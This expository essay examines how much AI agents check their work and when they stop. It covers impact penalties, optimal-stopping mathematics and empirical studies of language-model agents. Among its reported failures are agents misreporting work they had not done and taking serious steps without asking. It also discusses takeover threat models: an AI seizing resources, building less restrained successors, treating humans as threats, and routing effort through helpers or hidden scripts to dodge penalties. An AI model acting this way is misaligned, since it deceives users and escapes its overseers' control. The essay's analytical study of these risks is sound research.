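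One way to measure *R* is to list millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates how much switching it on would change the probabilities of different combinations of these values, and *R* is the largest change. The hope is that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing something on the list.

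After an agent has finished its job, the penalty still applies to anything more it does. Running the test again on the same computer changes almost nothing in the outside world, so the penalty is close to zero. Renting a thousand machines would have detectable effects, so the penalty would be larger. The penalty therefore discourages the agent from gathering resources but does little to stop it from rechecking its work.

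Setting μ is difficult. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lowering it in steps until the AI does something useful. But the AI might do nothing for a million steps, and the next step might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. Some jobs may have no safe range at all, because news that the AI did something could itself change the world. They suggest exempting chosen effects or splitting a job between AIs. For example, to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, one AI could work out the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical, each acting as if the other were switched off. Either coordinate alone has no effect, so each AI can treat its own output as harmless.

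A penalty also gives the agent something new to be unsure about. *soft optimizer* warns that a low-impact AI would still try as hard as possible to push its impact toward zero. It might then keep checking that it had disturbed nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein worry more about self-modification, because the AI calculates *R* with its own probability estimates and might change how it makes them. They reason that an AI committed to low impact should want its later versions to keep that commitment, but they don't find this argument fully reassuring.

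### Robust laziness

In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from the same online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against relying on any disposition to do just enough. They accept that training could produce a language model that talks and performs like a lazy, easily satisfied person, but they predict that the laziness wouldn't last in an AI capable of, say, curing cancer.

They also expect companies to avoid lazy AI because persistent agents, such as OpenAI's o1, are more profitable. This argument doesn't distinguish between persisting until a task is done and persisting afterward. A customer wants a coding agent to keep trying while the test fails, but once the test passes, more work uses computing time and makes the customer wait. Companies can therefore profit from an agent that keeps trying until it succeeds and then stops promptly.

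*Can we just make it lazy?* also offers a thought experiment. A very lazy person who could easily create a hard-working servant would do so and hand over all future work. A lazy superintelligence might build an AI that isn't lazy, or remove its own laziness, if that took little effort. The paper summarizes this as "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium." This is Armstrong's argument again, and the same reply applies to small jobs, because an agent that has repaired the test has no work left to hand over. The argument is much stronger for a large, unfinished job, where building a helper may be the easiest way to finish. Even then, it requires the helper to be less easily satisfied than its maker, and a coding agent that hands work to a copy of itself gets a helper with the same inclination to stop.

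They also argue that a more intelligent agent can achieve more with the same effort, so laziness restrains it less and less. That seems right for an agent limited only by how hard it works. It is less of a worry for an agent with a small goal, since becoming smarter would not make Sia want more than a quart of milk. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that can be satisfied might still kill everyone. One that needed only a few solar systems would start by taking the Earth apart, and any AI might see humans as a threat because they could build a rival. The first danger requires an enormous goal, while the second could arise with a smaller one, but only if the AI still had something to protect after finishing its job.

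Their central reason is that "Push on reality in the following direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for a mind's planning than pushing a little, not too hard, and never building anything that pushes harder. They expect that even a large international effort to penalize AIs for overdoing things in training would produce only a superficial fix. They see this as a recurring lesson of research on the problem, and the designs in this section fit that description fairly well. A satisficer accepts a maximizer as a replacement, and a penalty may change when the agent rewrites itself. But these are mostly results about decision rules that people wrote down for ideal agents. These results give some reason to doubt that anyone can specify a stable form of "enough", but much less reason to think that training can't produce one.

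## How much checking is worthwhile when each check has a cost?

Even a maximizer with no special design stops checking once it would lose more than it would gain from another check. Optimal stopping, the mathematics of deciding when to stop observing and act, can be used to calculate how many checks it makes before stopping.

Much of the subject goes back to statistical testing. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, let the tester decide after each observation whether to take another, instead of fixing the number beforehand. The tester compares how well two hypotheses predict the observations so far, and stops when one is far enough ahead. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948) that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. In a later version, the tester pays a fixed price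 for each observation and a penalty for accepting the wrong hypothesis. *Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter of notes on optimal stopping from UCLA's mathematics department, shows that the decision to stop then depends only on how probable each hypothesis is now, not on the money already spent.

### Three checks or twenty-six

Suppose the coding agent has just repaired the failing test, and the repair has a 10% chance of containing a fault. Each check finds an existing fault half the time, the agent can fix any fault it finds with no extra effort, and a correct repair is worth 1.

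Out of 1,000 such repairs, 100 are faulty. The first check finds 50 of them, so it adds 0.05 to the chance of success. Of the 950 repairs that pass, 50 still have a fault. A second check would find 25 of those, so it would add 25/950, or about 0.026. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

| Check | Chance of a fault if all earlier checks were clean | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
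| 1 | 10% | 0.050 |
| 2 | 5.3% | 0.026 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 0.014 |
| 4 | 1.4% | 0.007 |

If a check costs 0.01, the agent runs three and stops, because the fourth would cost more than it is worth. The agent is still 1.4% unsure at that point, and it could reduce this doubt but has no reason to. (If an earlier check finds the fault, the agent fixes it and stops at once, since this example has only one fault to find.)

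If each check has a cost of one billionth, the agent stops after 26 checks. Reducing the cost by a factor of ten million adds only 23 checks, because each clean check roughly halves the value of the next. Every further check is worth running only if the cost is exactly zero.

### Why looking one check ahead is enough

This agent compares the next check's cost with that check's benefit alone. It has no reason to run a fourth check for the sake of a fifth, because the fifth is worth even less than the fourth, and worth nothing if the fourth finds the fault. Once a check isn't worth its cost, no later check will be, whatever the agent sees in the meantime.

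Problems with this property are called "monotone". *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, another chapter of the UCLA notes, proves that looking one step ahead is optimal for them if the number of steps is limited. The result also holds without a limit if the reward is bounded and the costs only add up, as they do here.

One of the chapter's own examples is very close to this one. A proofreader expects λ misprints on average, and each reading catches each remaining misprint with probability *p*. A reading costs *c*₁ and a misprint left in the text costs *c*₂. The proofreader should stop after *n* readings as soon as

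λ*p*(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ *c*₁/*c*₂

The left side is the number of misprints that the next reading should catch. With λ = 0.1 and *p* = 0.5, the formula gives three readings for a cost ratio of 0.01 and 26 for a ratio of one billionth.

Looking only one step ahead can fail when steps are useful only in combination. Suppose setting up a test server finds no faults itself but allows a check that finds nine in ten of them. After three clean checks, the two steps together are worth about 0.012. If they cost 0.005 each, they are worth taking, but an agent that looks one step ahead counts only the cost of the server and stops. Looking one step ahead can also fail when finding one bug makes others more likely, because a later check may then be worth more than the current one. Where an optimal rule exists, an agent that looks only one step ahead may stop too early, but it never continues when it should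 have stopped.

### When checks are free

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem showing that an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by making a free observation before it chooses. The agent expects to gain if the result could change which choice is best. A check that might reveal a fixable fault meets that condition, however small the chance. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson.

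Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the theorem's conclusion doesn't always hold. The theorem assumes, among other things, that making the observation doesn't affect anything success depends on. A test that writes to a live database violates this assumption, because running the test again could break something.

*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* mentions cases in which a rule of looking one step ahead always leads to another step, and is the worst rule available "since it has you continue forever and receive nothing". A coding agent with free checks is in this position if its repair has no value until it is delivered. Adding one more check would improve any plan with a fixed number of checks, but an agent that kept checking forever would never deliver the repair. There is therefore no best plan, and the agent would have to pick some large number of checks and stop there.

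Soares's broom doesn't have this problem, because the cauldron stays full while the broom keeps measuring. The classical argument is therefore more convincing for goals an agent can achieve while it is still working than for jobs that end with a delivery.

### Discounts and deadlines

An agent may also value a success less the later it comes. Let β be the fraction of the value that remains after the delay caused by one check. As before, *p* is the probability of success if the agent stops now, and *e* is what one more check would add. The agent should run the check only if

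β(*p* + *e*) > *p*

With β = 0.99, the agent again stops after three checks. A nearly certain success is worth almost 1, so losing 1% of that value is about the same as losing 0.01.

A discount has the same effect as a risk of losing everything. In the UCLA notes, a burglar gets away with each burglary with probability β and loses all his takings if he is caught. He should retire once his total reaches βμ/(1 − β), where μ is his average haul. If β is 0.9, that is nine average hauls. If each further check carries a 1% risk that the coding agent's run will crash before it reports, the agent should check as much as it would with a 1% discount per check.

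Discounting future rewards discourages an agent from checking only if checking delays the reward. The broom's cauldron is already full, so measuring the water again doesn't delay anything. Likewise, Gallow's Sia had a reason to hurry only until she had delivered the milk.

A report that comes after a hard deadline is worth nothing. If there is time for only two checks, the coding agent stops after two, although the third would have been worth its cost. If there is time for ten, an agent with a cost of 0.01 per check still stops after three, while one whose checks have no cost runs all ten and then reports. If the agent doesn't know when the deadline will come, but the chance of it coming is the same at every step, it faces the burglar's problem again, and the deadline works like a discount.

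### Costs that an agent can avoid

These calculations all use the agent's own utility, so the owner's expenses matter only as much as the agent cares about them, but it doesn't need to care much. If a check costs the owner 0.01, the agent stops after 26 checks even if it gives the owner's money only a ten-millionth of its proper weight.

*Mild optimization*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, says an agent would use up all the energy in the universe if, for every result it could achieve, it preferred another that took one more erg (a tiny unit of energy). If each erg carries a penalty that the agent can't avoid, this condition fails once another erg would improve the result by less than the penalty.

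An agent could gather resources that reduce the cost of each check, but in the worked example it would gain little by doing so. When each check subtracts 0.01 from the value of the outcome, the agent ends with a 98.75% chance of success and loses about 0.029 to checking on average, for a net value of about 0.959. Even unlimited checks with no such deduction couldn't raise that above 1, a gain of at most 0.041. The agent would therefore turn down a thousand extra machines if getting them subtracted more than 0.041 or carried a 5% risk of ruining the job.

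This limit is less reassuring if the agent is the superintelligence Bostrom had in mind, which could acquire resources with almost no effort, or if it has a million repairs ahead of it. The same machines would help with all the repairs, so free checks could be worth up to 41,000.

An agent could also have a helper do its checking. Suppose each check the agent runs lowers its net value by 0.01, and so does starting a helper, but the helper's checks don't lower it at all. Running three checks itself would give the agent a net value of 0.959. Starting a helper that runs a hundred would give it almost 0.99, so the agent starts the helper and does no checking itself. For this reason, Arbital proposes counting the effort of any second AI as the first one's effort.

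It is hard to say what should count, because a machine can leave behind many things simpler than a second AI. Arbital's example is a thermostat, which holds part of the world at a set temperature. The developer of a coding agent could add the tokens used by every copy the agent starts to the run's total. A script that the agent left on someone else's server would be easier to miss.

### Doubt that no check removes

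The worked example and the proofreading formula both assume that each check has an independent chance of finding the fault, but repeated runs of the same test miss the same faults.

Suppose the test can't detect one fault in five. If 100 of 1,000 repairs are faulty, the test may find the fault in 80 of them but can't in the other 20. Enough runs will catch nearly all of the 80, but the 20 remain among the 920 repairs that pass, so the chance that a passing repair is faulty never falls below about 2.2%. An agent that treated its runs as independent would estimate that chance at about 0.01% after ten clean runs, which is roughly 200 times too low.

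An agent that knew about the blind spot would be less confident, but it wouldn't have more reason to rerun the test. At a cost of 0.01 per run, it would still stop after three runs, but with a doubt of 3.2%. A colleague's review that caught half of the hidden faults and nothing else would then be worth about 0.011, so the agent should ask for it if it costs 0.01 but not if it costs 0.02.

### Telling the explanations apart

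GPT-6 Luna typically ran about three checks after a correct repair. A cost of 0.01 would produce that number in the worked example, but so would a habit of always checking three times. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to change the situation and see whether the number of checks changes.

The table shows what four agents would do with the same repair if every check came back clean. One weighs costs, one checks until it is 99% sure, one ignores costs and checks until its deadline, and one runs two checks out of habit. At first, each check costs 0.01 and there is time for eight checks.

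| Situation | Weighs costs | Wants 99% | Works to the deadline | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| A check costs a tenth as much | 6 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| The repair matters ten times as much | 6 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| There is time for twelve checks | 3 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| The chance of a fault is 30% | 5 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Only the agent that weighs costs responds when checks cost less or the stakes rise, and it responds only slightly. It adds one check when the repair is twice as important and three when it is ten times as important, so an experiment that changes the stakes only slightly could easily miss the effect. The last row distinguishes an agent with a standard from one with a habit, because a riskier repair needs more clean checks to reach 99%.

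A model's checking habits can be more complicated than "always check twice". A model trained with a penalty on long outputs might be brief on easy jobs and careful on hard ones out of habit. It might also have learned that people take more care with hospital software than with a hobby project, so if it checks more when the instructions mention a hospital, that could reflect this association rather than a judgment about the stakes. Varying the stated price per check is a better test, especially if the prices are unfamiliar. If a model checks more for a hospital but ignores a hundredfold change in price, habit is the more likely explanation.

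## How much do models check when they could check more?

Ordinary logs rarely show whether a model stopped because of costs, a deadline or habit, since nobody changes one condition while holding the others fixed. Researchers have made such controlled comparisons in small artificial tasks, where they set how much a check costs and what it can reveal.

### Measuring blocks for free

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic a task in which they could take measurements without limit or penalty. Each model had three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters tall, and had to stack two of them into the highest possible tower. It could measure any block, but each reading had a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height. The researchers told the models that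 several readings give a better idea of the true height, and added: "There is no limit to the number of measurements you can take".

Averaging several readings divides the typical error by the square root of their number. For a 9-centimeter block, the typical error is 0.9 centimeters after one reading, 0.45 after four and 0.09 after a hundred. Another reading always helps a little, so an agent whose only goal was the tower would take very many before stacking anything.

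In one transcript that Everitt and colleagues published, Gemini 1.5 Flash only had to find the height of one block. It took three readings (8.90, 10.47 and 8.41 cm), submitted their average of 9.26, and stopped. The true height was 9.46. The model was lucky to get that close, since the average of three readings of such a block is typically off by more than half a centimeter.

Everitt and colleagues excluded runs that hadn't finished within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100, so their results could leave out an agent that never stopped measuring. They report that such runs occurred rarely with the larger and newer models and occasionally with the smaller ones. Weaker models also sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement. We can't tell from the number of measurements alone whether such a model is being careful or is caught in a loop of copying its own output.

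The main finding is that every model took significantly fewer readings per block when it had to build something with the blocks than when it only had to report a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to make two towers of roughly equal height from five blocks. It measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then wrote "However, for now, I'll proceed". Three of its five readings were above 10 centimeters, taller than any block in the experiment, and it built a poor pair of towers.

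Measuring less can be sensible when the job is to stack the two tallest blocks, because the builder only needs to know which two they are. Gemini 1.5 Pro did this well in another run. It measured four blocks once, then remeasured the two that looked tallest until it had four readings of each, and built the highest possible tower. But most models often picked the wrong blocks, so they had usually measured too little for the job.

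### Scoring effort separately from skill

A bad tower could also mean that the model is bad at measuring. To separate the two, Everitt and colleagues define a score for goal-directedness, by which they mean how far a model uses the abilities it has to reach the goal it was given:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full − random)

Here "actual" is the average height of the model's towers, "random" is the average for an agent that picks blocks at random, and "full" is what the model would achieve if it used all its skill. The estimate of "full" comes from a task in which the model measured a single block. A simulation adds errors like the model's to the blocks' true heights, stacks the two blocks that then look tallest, and repeats this 10,000 times.

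Suppose random towers average 15 centimeters, full use of the model's skill would give 18, and its actual towers average 17.4. The model has gained 2.4 of a possible 3 centimeters, so its score is 0.8. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its skill allows.

Most models scored below 1 on the tower task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1, and their shortfall was small enough to be chance. To test whether the tower task's longer conversation hurt performance, the researchers also led the Gemini models through the measurements one block at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better that way, so length wasn't the main cause of the low scores.

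These results are evidence against the idea that the models maximized the tower's height and treated measuring as having no downside. They don't settle what limited the measuring. Neither job had a stated penalty for measuring, so an agent that responded only to stated penalties had no reason to measure less in one of them. But building a tower involves more blocks and steps, so a model with a learned sense of how long a job should take would measure each block fewer times. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly. The models' behavior here would look the same whether it came from a habit of brevity or from a real penalty for each extra step.

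The experiment is also better evidence about the assistants of early 2025 than about today's agents. The researchers queried the models in March and April 2025, and the oldest was GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tried models that write out long reasoning before they act, but left them out of the results because those models often made up the environment's replies.

### Searching with a broken tool

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models by making checking useless instead of effortless. They deliberately broke an agent's search tool and recorded when the agent stopped using it. These agents had no finished result to verify, so they weren't over-verifying, but the experiment can still show what influences an agent's decision to stop.

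The agent has to answer a question using facts from two of ten paragraphs. It can take up to eight actions, including giving the answer. When the search tool is broken, every search returns a paragraph from another question. In other versions the tool recovers after one, two or three failures, starts failing at the third result, or works throughout. Giving up at the first bad result would therefore lose answers the agent could have found, but an agent that never gave up would use all its actions on a tool that stays broken.

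After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result had been useful. They then discarded the copy so the question couldn't influence the run. Every model whose judgments they recorded called a broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. But when the models first found a paragraph with the needed facts, most of them called it useful 77–98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, did so 57% of the time.

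The seven agents mostly kept searching even after five results in a row that they had called useless. Five of them answered on at most 7% of questions at that point, and Qwen3-8B answered on 1 of 292. Claude Haiku 4.5 used up its whole budget on 282 of 284 such questions. When the harness forced it to answer after the fifth useless result, it got 114 of them right from memory.

A mistaken belief that more searching would help doesn't explain this well. Zhang and colleagues asked three of the smaller models to estimate their chance of success if they continued and if they answered at once. The models' estimates were wrong in different directions, and the models didn't act on them. By Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates, answering at once was the better choice at 595 points, but it answered at 32 of them.

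The basic instructions don't mention that agents are limited to eight actions or that an unanswered question counts as wrong, so an agent might reasonably keep trying.

### Evidence or the clock?

So the researchers told the agents both things, let them answer from memory, and showed them a countdown of their remaining actions. The three smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), now answered more often. But when the tool was broken, 51–79% of their answers came on the last action.

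When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget to sixteen actions, the median answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The agents made roughly twice as many tool calls but were right no more often. This is the clearest example in this section of agents working until the deadline. Qwen3-32B, a larger open model, answered around the sixth action under the original budget and only about one action later under the doubled one. It still made 46% more calls, with no gain in accuracy.

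If an agent's tool has been broken from the start and the agent answers at its sixth action, it may have stopped because it saw five useless results or because five steps had gone by. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues compare decisions at the same step in runs with different histories. In some runs, the agent has judged every result so far useless. In others, it has judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. They subtract the rate of answering in the mixed runs from the rate in the all-useless runs.

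Suppose that after five results, an agent answers in 40% of the runs where every result was useless and 10% of the runs where only some were. Its score is the difference, +30 points, so repeated failures make it more likely to answer. An agent that decides when to answer based only on a clock or a deadline scores zero, because both groups are compared at the same step. A negative score means the agent answers more readily when it has found something useful, which can be reasonable. The comparison leaves out the last permitted action, when every agent has to answer or fail.

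The table gives this difference in percentage points for the four open models.

| Model | Basic instructions | Budget stated | Budget and price stated | Rule stated | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −11 | −18 | −18 | −31 | +33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2 | −10 | −17 | +9 | +37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −6 | −20 | −19 | −18 | +33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −7 | 0 | +9 | +8 | +33 |

With the basic instructions, no open model became more likely to stop as it got more useless results. The researchers repeated the test on 300 new questions and found the same pattern.

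### Prices, rules and stakes

Answering only at the deadline can be reasonable. If searches carry no penalty and the tool might recover, an agent loses nothing by using every search first. A maximizer would therefore behave the same way as a model that simply reacts to a countdown, even when the budget is doubled. Adding a penalty for each search can tell them apart.

Zhang and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer and deducted 0.05 for each search or lookup. When the harness forced the smaller models to answer after five useless results, they were right only about one time in six. Making seven calls to a tool that wasn't helping therefore lost more points (0.35) than an answer would earn on average, so an agent that considered the deductions should have stopped early. The smaller models still gave 53–86% of their answers on the last allowed action, and they did no better than with the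 budget alone.

The larger models responded in some way to the penalty for each search. Qwen3-32B's decisions to stop depended slightly on the evidence, but the effect was indistinguishable from chance when the researchers compared runs on the same question. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question once its instructions included the penalty, and its average score after subtracting penalties rose by about 0.15. But it stopped about as readily after mixed results as after a run of failures, whereas an agent weighing the penalty would also consider what the next search was likely to find. Haiku's instructions also introduced the budget and permission to answer from memory, and the researchers didn't test those without the penalty, so the penalty may not be what changed its behavior.

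The instructions also included a rule to stop searching and answer from memory after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it in part. The other two small models answered early regardless of what they had found. Giving the small models a running count of useless results and asking them to weigh continuing against answering didn't make them stop at five either.

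The rule worked when the harness enforced it by taking the search tools away after the fifth useless result. Across all the versions of the task, average success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, with the largest gain for Haiku (from 50.1% to 59.8%). The gain in success is the meaningful result, because the large positive numbers in the table's last column simply reflect the harness making the decision. These agents could already detect that the tool was broken, and they did better when ordinary software acted on this by ending the search.

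More reasoning didn't fix this. When Qwen3-32B wrote out its thinking before each action, it stopped sooner but was no better at choosing when to stop. It answered from memory on 97% of questions with a broken tool, compared with 11% when it didn't write out its thinking. When the tool recovered after two failures, it answered 47% of the questions before seeing a real result.

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without prompting. It scored +12 points in a looser version of the same-step comparison, based on when the tool failed rather than on the model's own judgments. It still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the harness would have stepped in. It was among the strongest models in the experiment, so stronger models may handle this better, but one model on 100 questions is weak evidence of a trend.

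None of these tests made a right answer worth more. The closest was the block-tower test, in which Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". Encouragement improved its towers and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks, but even the encouraged model fell far short of what its skill allowed. The effect could come from a judgment that the tower now mattered more, but it could just as well come from human writing, in which people try harder when encouraged. A cleaner test would offer ten times as many points for the same answer while keeping the price of each search fixed. Neither team did this, so their results don't show whether any model adjusts its checking to the stakes.

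### Checking again before answering

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and researchers call it "overthinking" when a model keeps reasoning after it has found its answer. Of the behaviors studied in the laboratory, this is the closest to making sure, because the model is going back over a result it already has.

Researchers measure how long a model keeps reasoning after it reaches its answer by asking for a provisional answer at successive points. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) used this method to find the earliest step at which the provisional answer matched the final one. In five models, 41–52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step. The strongest of the five, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, used more than half its tokens after that step to recheck, rephrase and rederive the answer.

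Spending half the effort after first reaching the answer amounts to roughly one full recheck, like solving a problem, then solving it again from scratch and getting the same number. The figure also relies on hindsight, since the model may have had good reason at the time to doubt an answer that turned out to be its last. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a different marker, the first sentence by which a program can extract an answer and confirm that it is correct, and doesn't assume that everything after it is redundant.

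*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (October 2026) reports a larger set of measurements, from six models run 16 times on each question. The models used 8,281 tokens of reasoning on average and were right 71.78% of the time. On the paper's own index of overthinking, they scored between 41.1% and 74.4%. The amount of reasoning also varied between attempts by the same model at the same question, so these models don't seem to have a fixed number of checks for a given problem.

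Rechecking can also lead a reasoning model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The earlier worked example didn't have this risk, because a check could only find a fault and so at worst wasted time. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls this "harmful" overthinking and distinguishes it from "verbose" overthinking, where the extra text changes nothing.

*Know When to Stop*, a July 2026 paper, examines 960 attempts by a small model, Nemotron-4B, at problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Wrong attempts contain more repeated calculations and more remarks like "can't be right" than correct attempts of the same length. The researchers suspect that these cycles of doubt and recalculation push the reasoning off course. The comparison alone can't establish that, because a model struggling with a hard problem will probably both express more doubt and get the answer wrong.

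Models don't make all their checks at the end. Researchers had described overthinking by 2024, but *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) reports that the open model QwQ-32B seldom continued for long after reaching the correct answer to problems about networks of points and lines. It still spent a substantial part of its reasoning on checks along the way to an answer.

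*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of research on how these models work internally, reports that their internal activity contains signals of whether an answer is correct, but that they don't reliably use those signals to stop checking. Similarly, the agents with the broken search tool could identify a useless result but still searched again. A habit of rechecking would explain both behaviors, but a very low cost per token would also explain the overthinking. Token counts can't distinguish between these explanations unless researchers also vary the cost per token.

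### Holding a quantity at its target

In all these experiments, the model has to work out how much is enough. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested goals with a set point, a level that the model should neither fall short of nor exceed. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small and now old, and each model played every game ten times, for 100 steps each time.

In the simplest game, the model controls one level, which drifts at random by between −5 and +3 units per step. Each step, the model chooses how many units to add and earns a point for each one. If the level is more than 10 units from its target, the model loses 10 points for every unit of that distance. Its input at every step lists the gains and losses separately, along with the whole history of the game. A run can't end early, so "stopping" means adding zero units until the level comes back down.

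Both models largely succeeded. They kept the level close to its target and added nothing when it was already high enough.

When the models had two independent levels to control, both sometimes lost control of one. In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second level after it had passed its target. That level ended 227 units too high. In another run, it began adding larger and larger amounts. At step 99, it added 325 units to a level that was already more than 10,000 above its target, which earned 325 points and lost more than 100,000 under the game's formula.

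Another game rewards the model for collecting two goods, with each additional unit of a good worth less than the last. Claude 3.5 Haiku collected both at first, but only one of them from step 11 onward. By the last step, ten units of the neglected good would have been worth nearly seven times as much as the ten units it collected, even before counting a separate penalty for imbalance. A hint in the instructions about balancing the two goods improved the results, but some runs still went wrong. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a LessWrong post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, adds that models that had gone wrong in this way usually didn't recover.

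Pihlakas and Kuriakose see a resemblance to the runaway maximizer of classical theory. In both cases a quantity grows without limit, and the models' instructions may have encouraged this, since they end by asking the models to "optimise for the best rewards". But the classical agent gathers more because more raises its expected score, while these models lowered their scores with almost every extra unit. We also can't tell from the selected runs how often models fail, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose set out to describe the patterns and didn't publish overall scores. Some runs went well from start to finish.

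One proposed explanation is that the models had begun to copy their own earlier moves. The run that ended with 325 units supports this, because its additions went 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, and near the end 310, 315, 320, 325, as if the model were continuing a list of numbers. The game allowed a request for a million units at once, so a model that was only trying to get as much as possible could have made one. Copying can also lead a model to take too little. In a game about harvesting potatoes that grow back, GPT-4o mini settled into taking 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4. It was still doing so at step 100, although the field had long been full and it could have taken more at every step.

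## Do agents in everyday use stop too early or too late?

Agents in everyday use sometimes stop too early and sometimes too late. In collections of complaints and failed runs, they went on too long at least twice as often as they stopped too early. But in many of the long runs, the agent was stuck on unfinished work. Early stops are also easy to undercount, because an agent can stop early and still report that everything is done.

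### Counting early and late stops

Premature termination means ending a run before meeting the task's requirements. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) call the opposite a "termination miss", where the agent keeps going after completing the task. They separately list a "step loop", where the agent repeats earlier steps for no good reason. It would be a termination miss if the programmer's agent kept editing after the failing test had passed, and a step loop if it kept trying the same unsuccessful repair.

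In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) counted failures in 1,642 records of multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents divide up a job and message each other. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and found 6,623 complaints about how an agent had handled a job.

| Behavior | Share of failures (Cemri and colleagues) | Share of complaints (Mittal and colleagues) |
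|---|---|---|
| Stopped before the task was finished | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Did not recognize that the task was complete | 12.4% | No separate category |
| Repeated steps or ran on without progress | 15.7% | 15.4% |

Because these are shares of failures, they don't tell us how often an ordinary run ends too early or too late.

The multi-agent figures come from older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they vary with the software that connects the agents. That software probably matters a lot here, because a plain message that would end a single agent's run prompts another reply when two agents take turns. The exchange then continues until one of them recognizes that the job is over. A language model also did most of the labeling, which may not be reliable. When Bi and colleagues asked models to diagnose failed runs, the best one, GPT-5.1, was right only 18% of the time, though that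 task was harder than marking every fault in a record because the model had to identify the one that caused the failure.

The Reddit complaints are more recent, from January 2025 to June 2026, and most come from communities about coding agents or running models on personal computers. One user's agent "apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times", as Mittal and colleagues paraphrase the post. That run was long because the agent malfunctioned while trying to end it, which is nearly the opposite of continuing to work to become more certain.

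Mittal and colleagues have no category for agents that keep checking finished work. They first listed failures from 120 posts, then had a language model search larger and larger samples, up to a tenth of all the posts, for kinds of failure not on the list. They stopped when a search found nothing new. If endless rechecking were a common complaint, the searches would probably have found it. Milder cases may be among the 9.1% of complaints that were about agents using far more time or money than the job deserved. One experienced user reported now requiring approval before the agent "begins another costly review cycle".

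Early stops can also be classified as misreporting. About 10% of the complaints were about agents that reported work they hadn't done. In one, the agent said it had updated 15 files as asked, but the user later found that it had missed one. Mittal and colleagues count this as misreporting, although the run also ended before the task was complete. If all such complaints counted as early stops, the early share would rise from 4.5% to nearly 15%, about the same as the share for running on without progress. The true figure is somewhere in between, since an agent can misreport a step and still finish the job.

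The number of complaints also depends on what people choose to post about. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users as well, showing each one descriptions of five kinds of failure. Of the 17 people who read about an agent running on without progress, 11 had experienced it. Users rated premature termination 2.35 out of 5 for severity, well below most other failures, so they may underreport it. Across all 23 kinds of failure, the number of Reddit complaints barely correlated with the share of surveyed users who had experienced the problem. We therefore can't conclude from the complaints that agents run on three times as often as they quit early.

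The same goes for stops to ask a question, which made up a large part of the stops in Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code. Complaints that an agent took a serious step without asking (4.2%) were more than three times as common as complaints that it asked when it should have gone ahead (1.2%). At least among people who post on Reddit, agents seem to annoy users less by stopping to ask than by failing to ask.

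### How runs end on one benchmark

A benchmark that records how every run ended doesn't depend on what people choose to report. *FDE-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can configure the environment where a piece of software will run. Of 952 graded runs, 226 reached a limit on steps or time. When the benchmark replayed the work from those 226 runs, 123 passed.

In about a fifth of the 639 successful runs, the agent had a working result but hadn't submitted it when time ran out. Few of the successful code repairs in Cim and colleagues' study hit a limit, so agents seem to be much slower to finish configuration jobs, or the limits on those jobs are tighter. The count doesn't show how many agents were rechecking a finished configuration when time ran out and how many had only just got it working.

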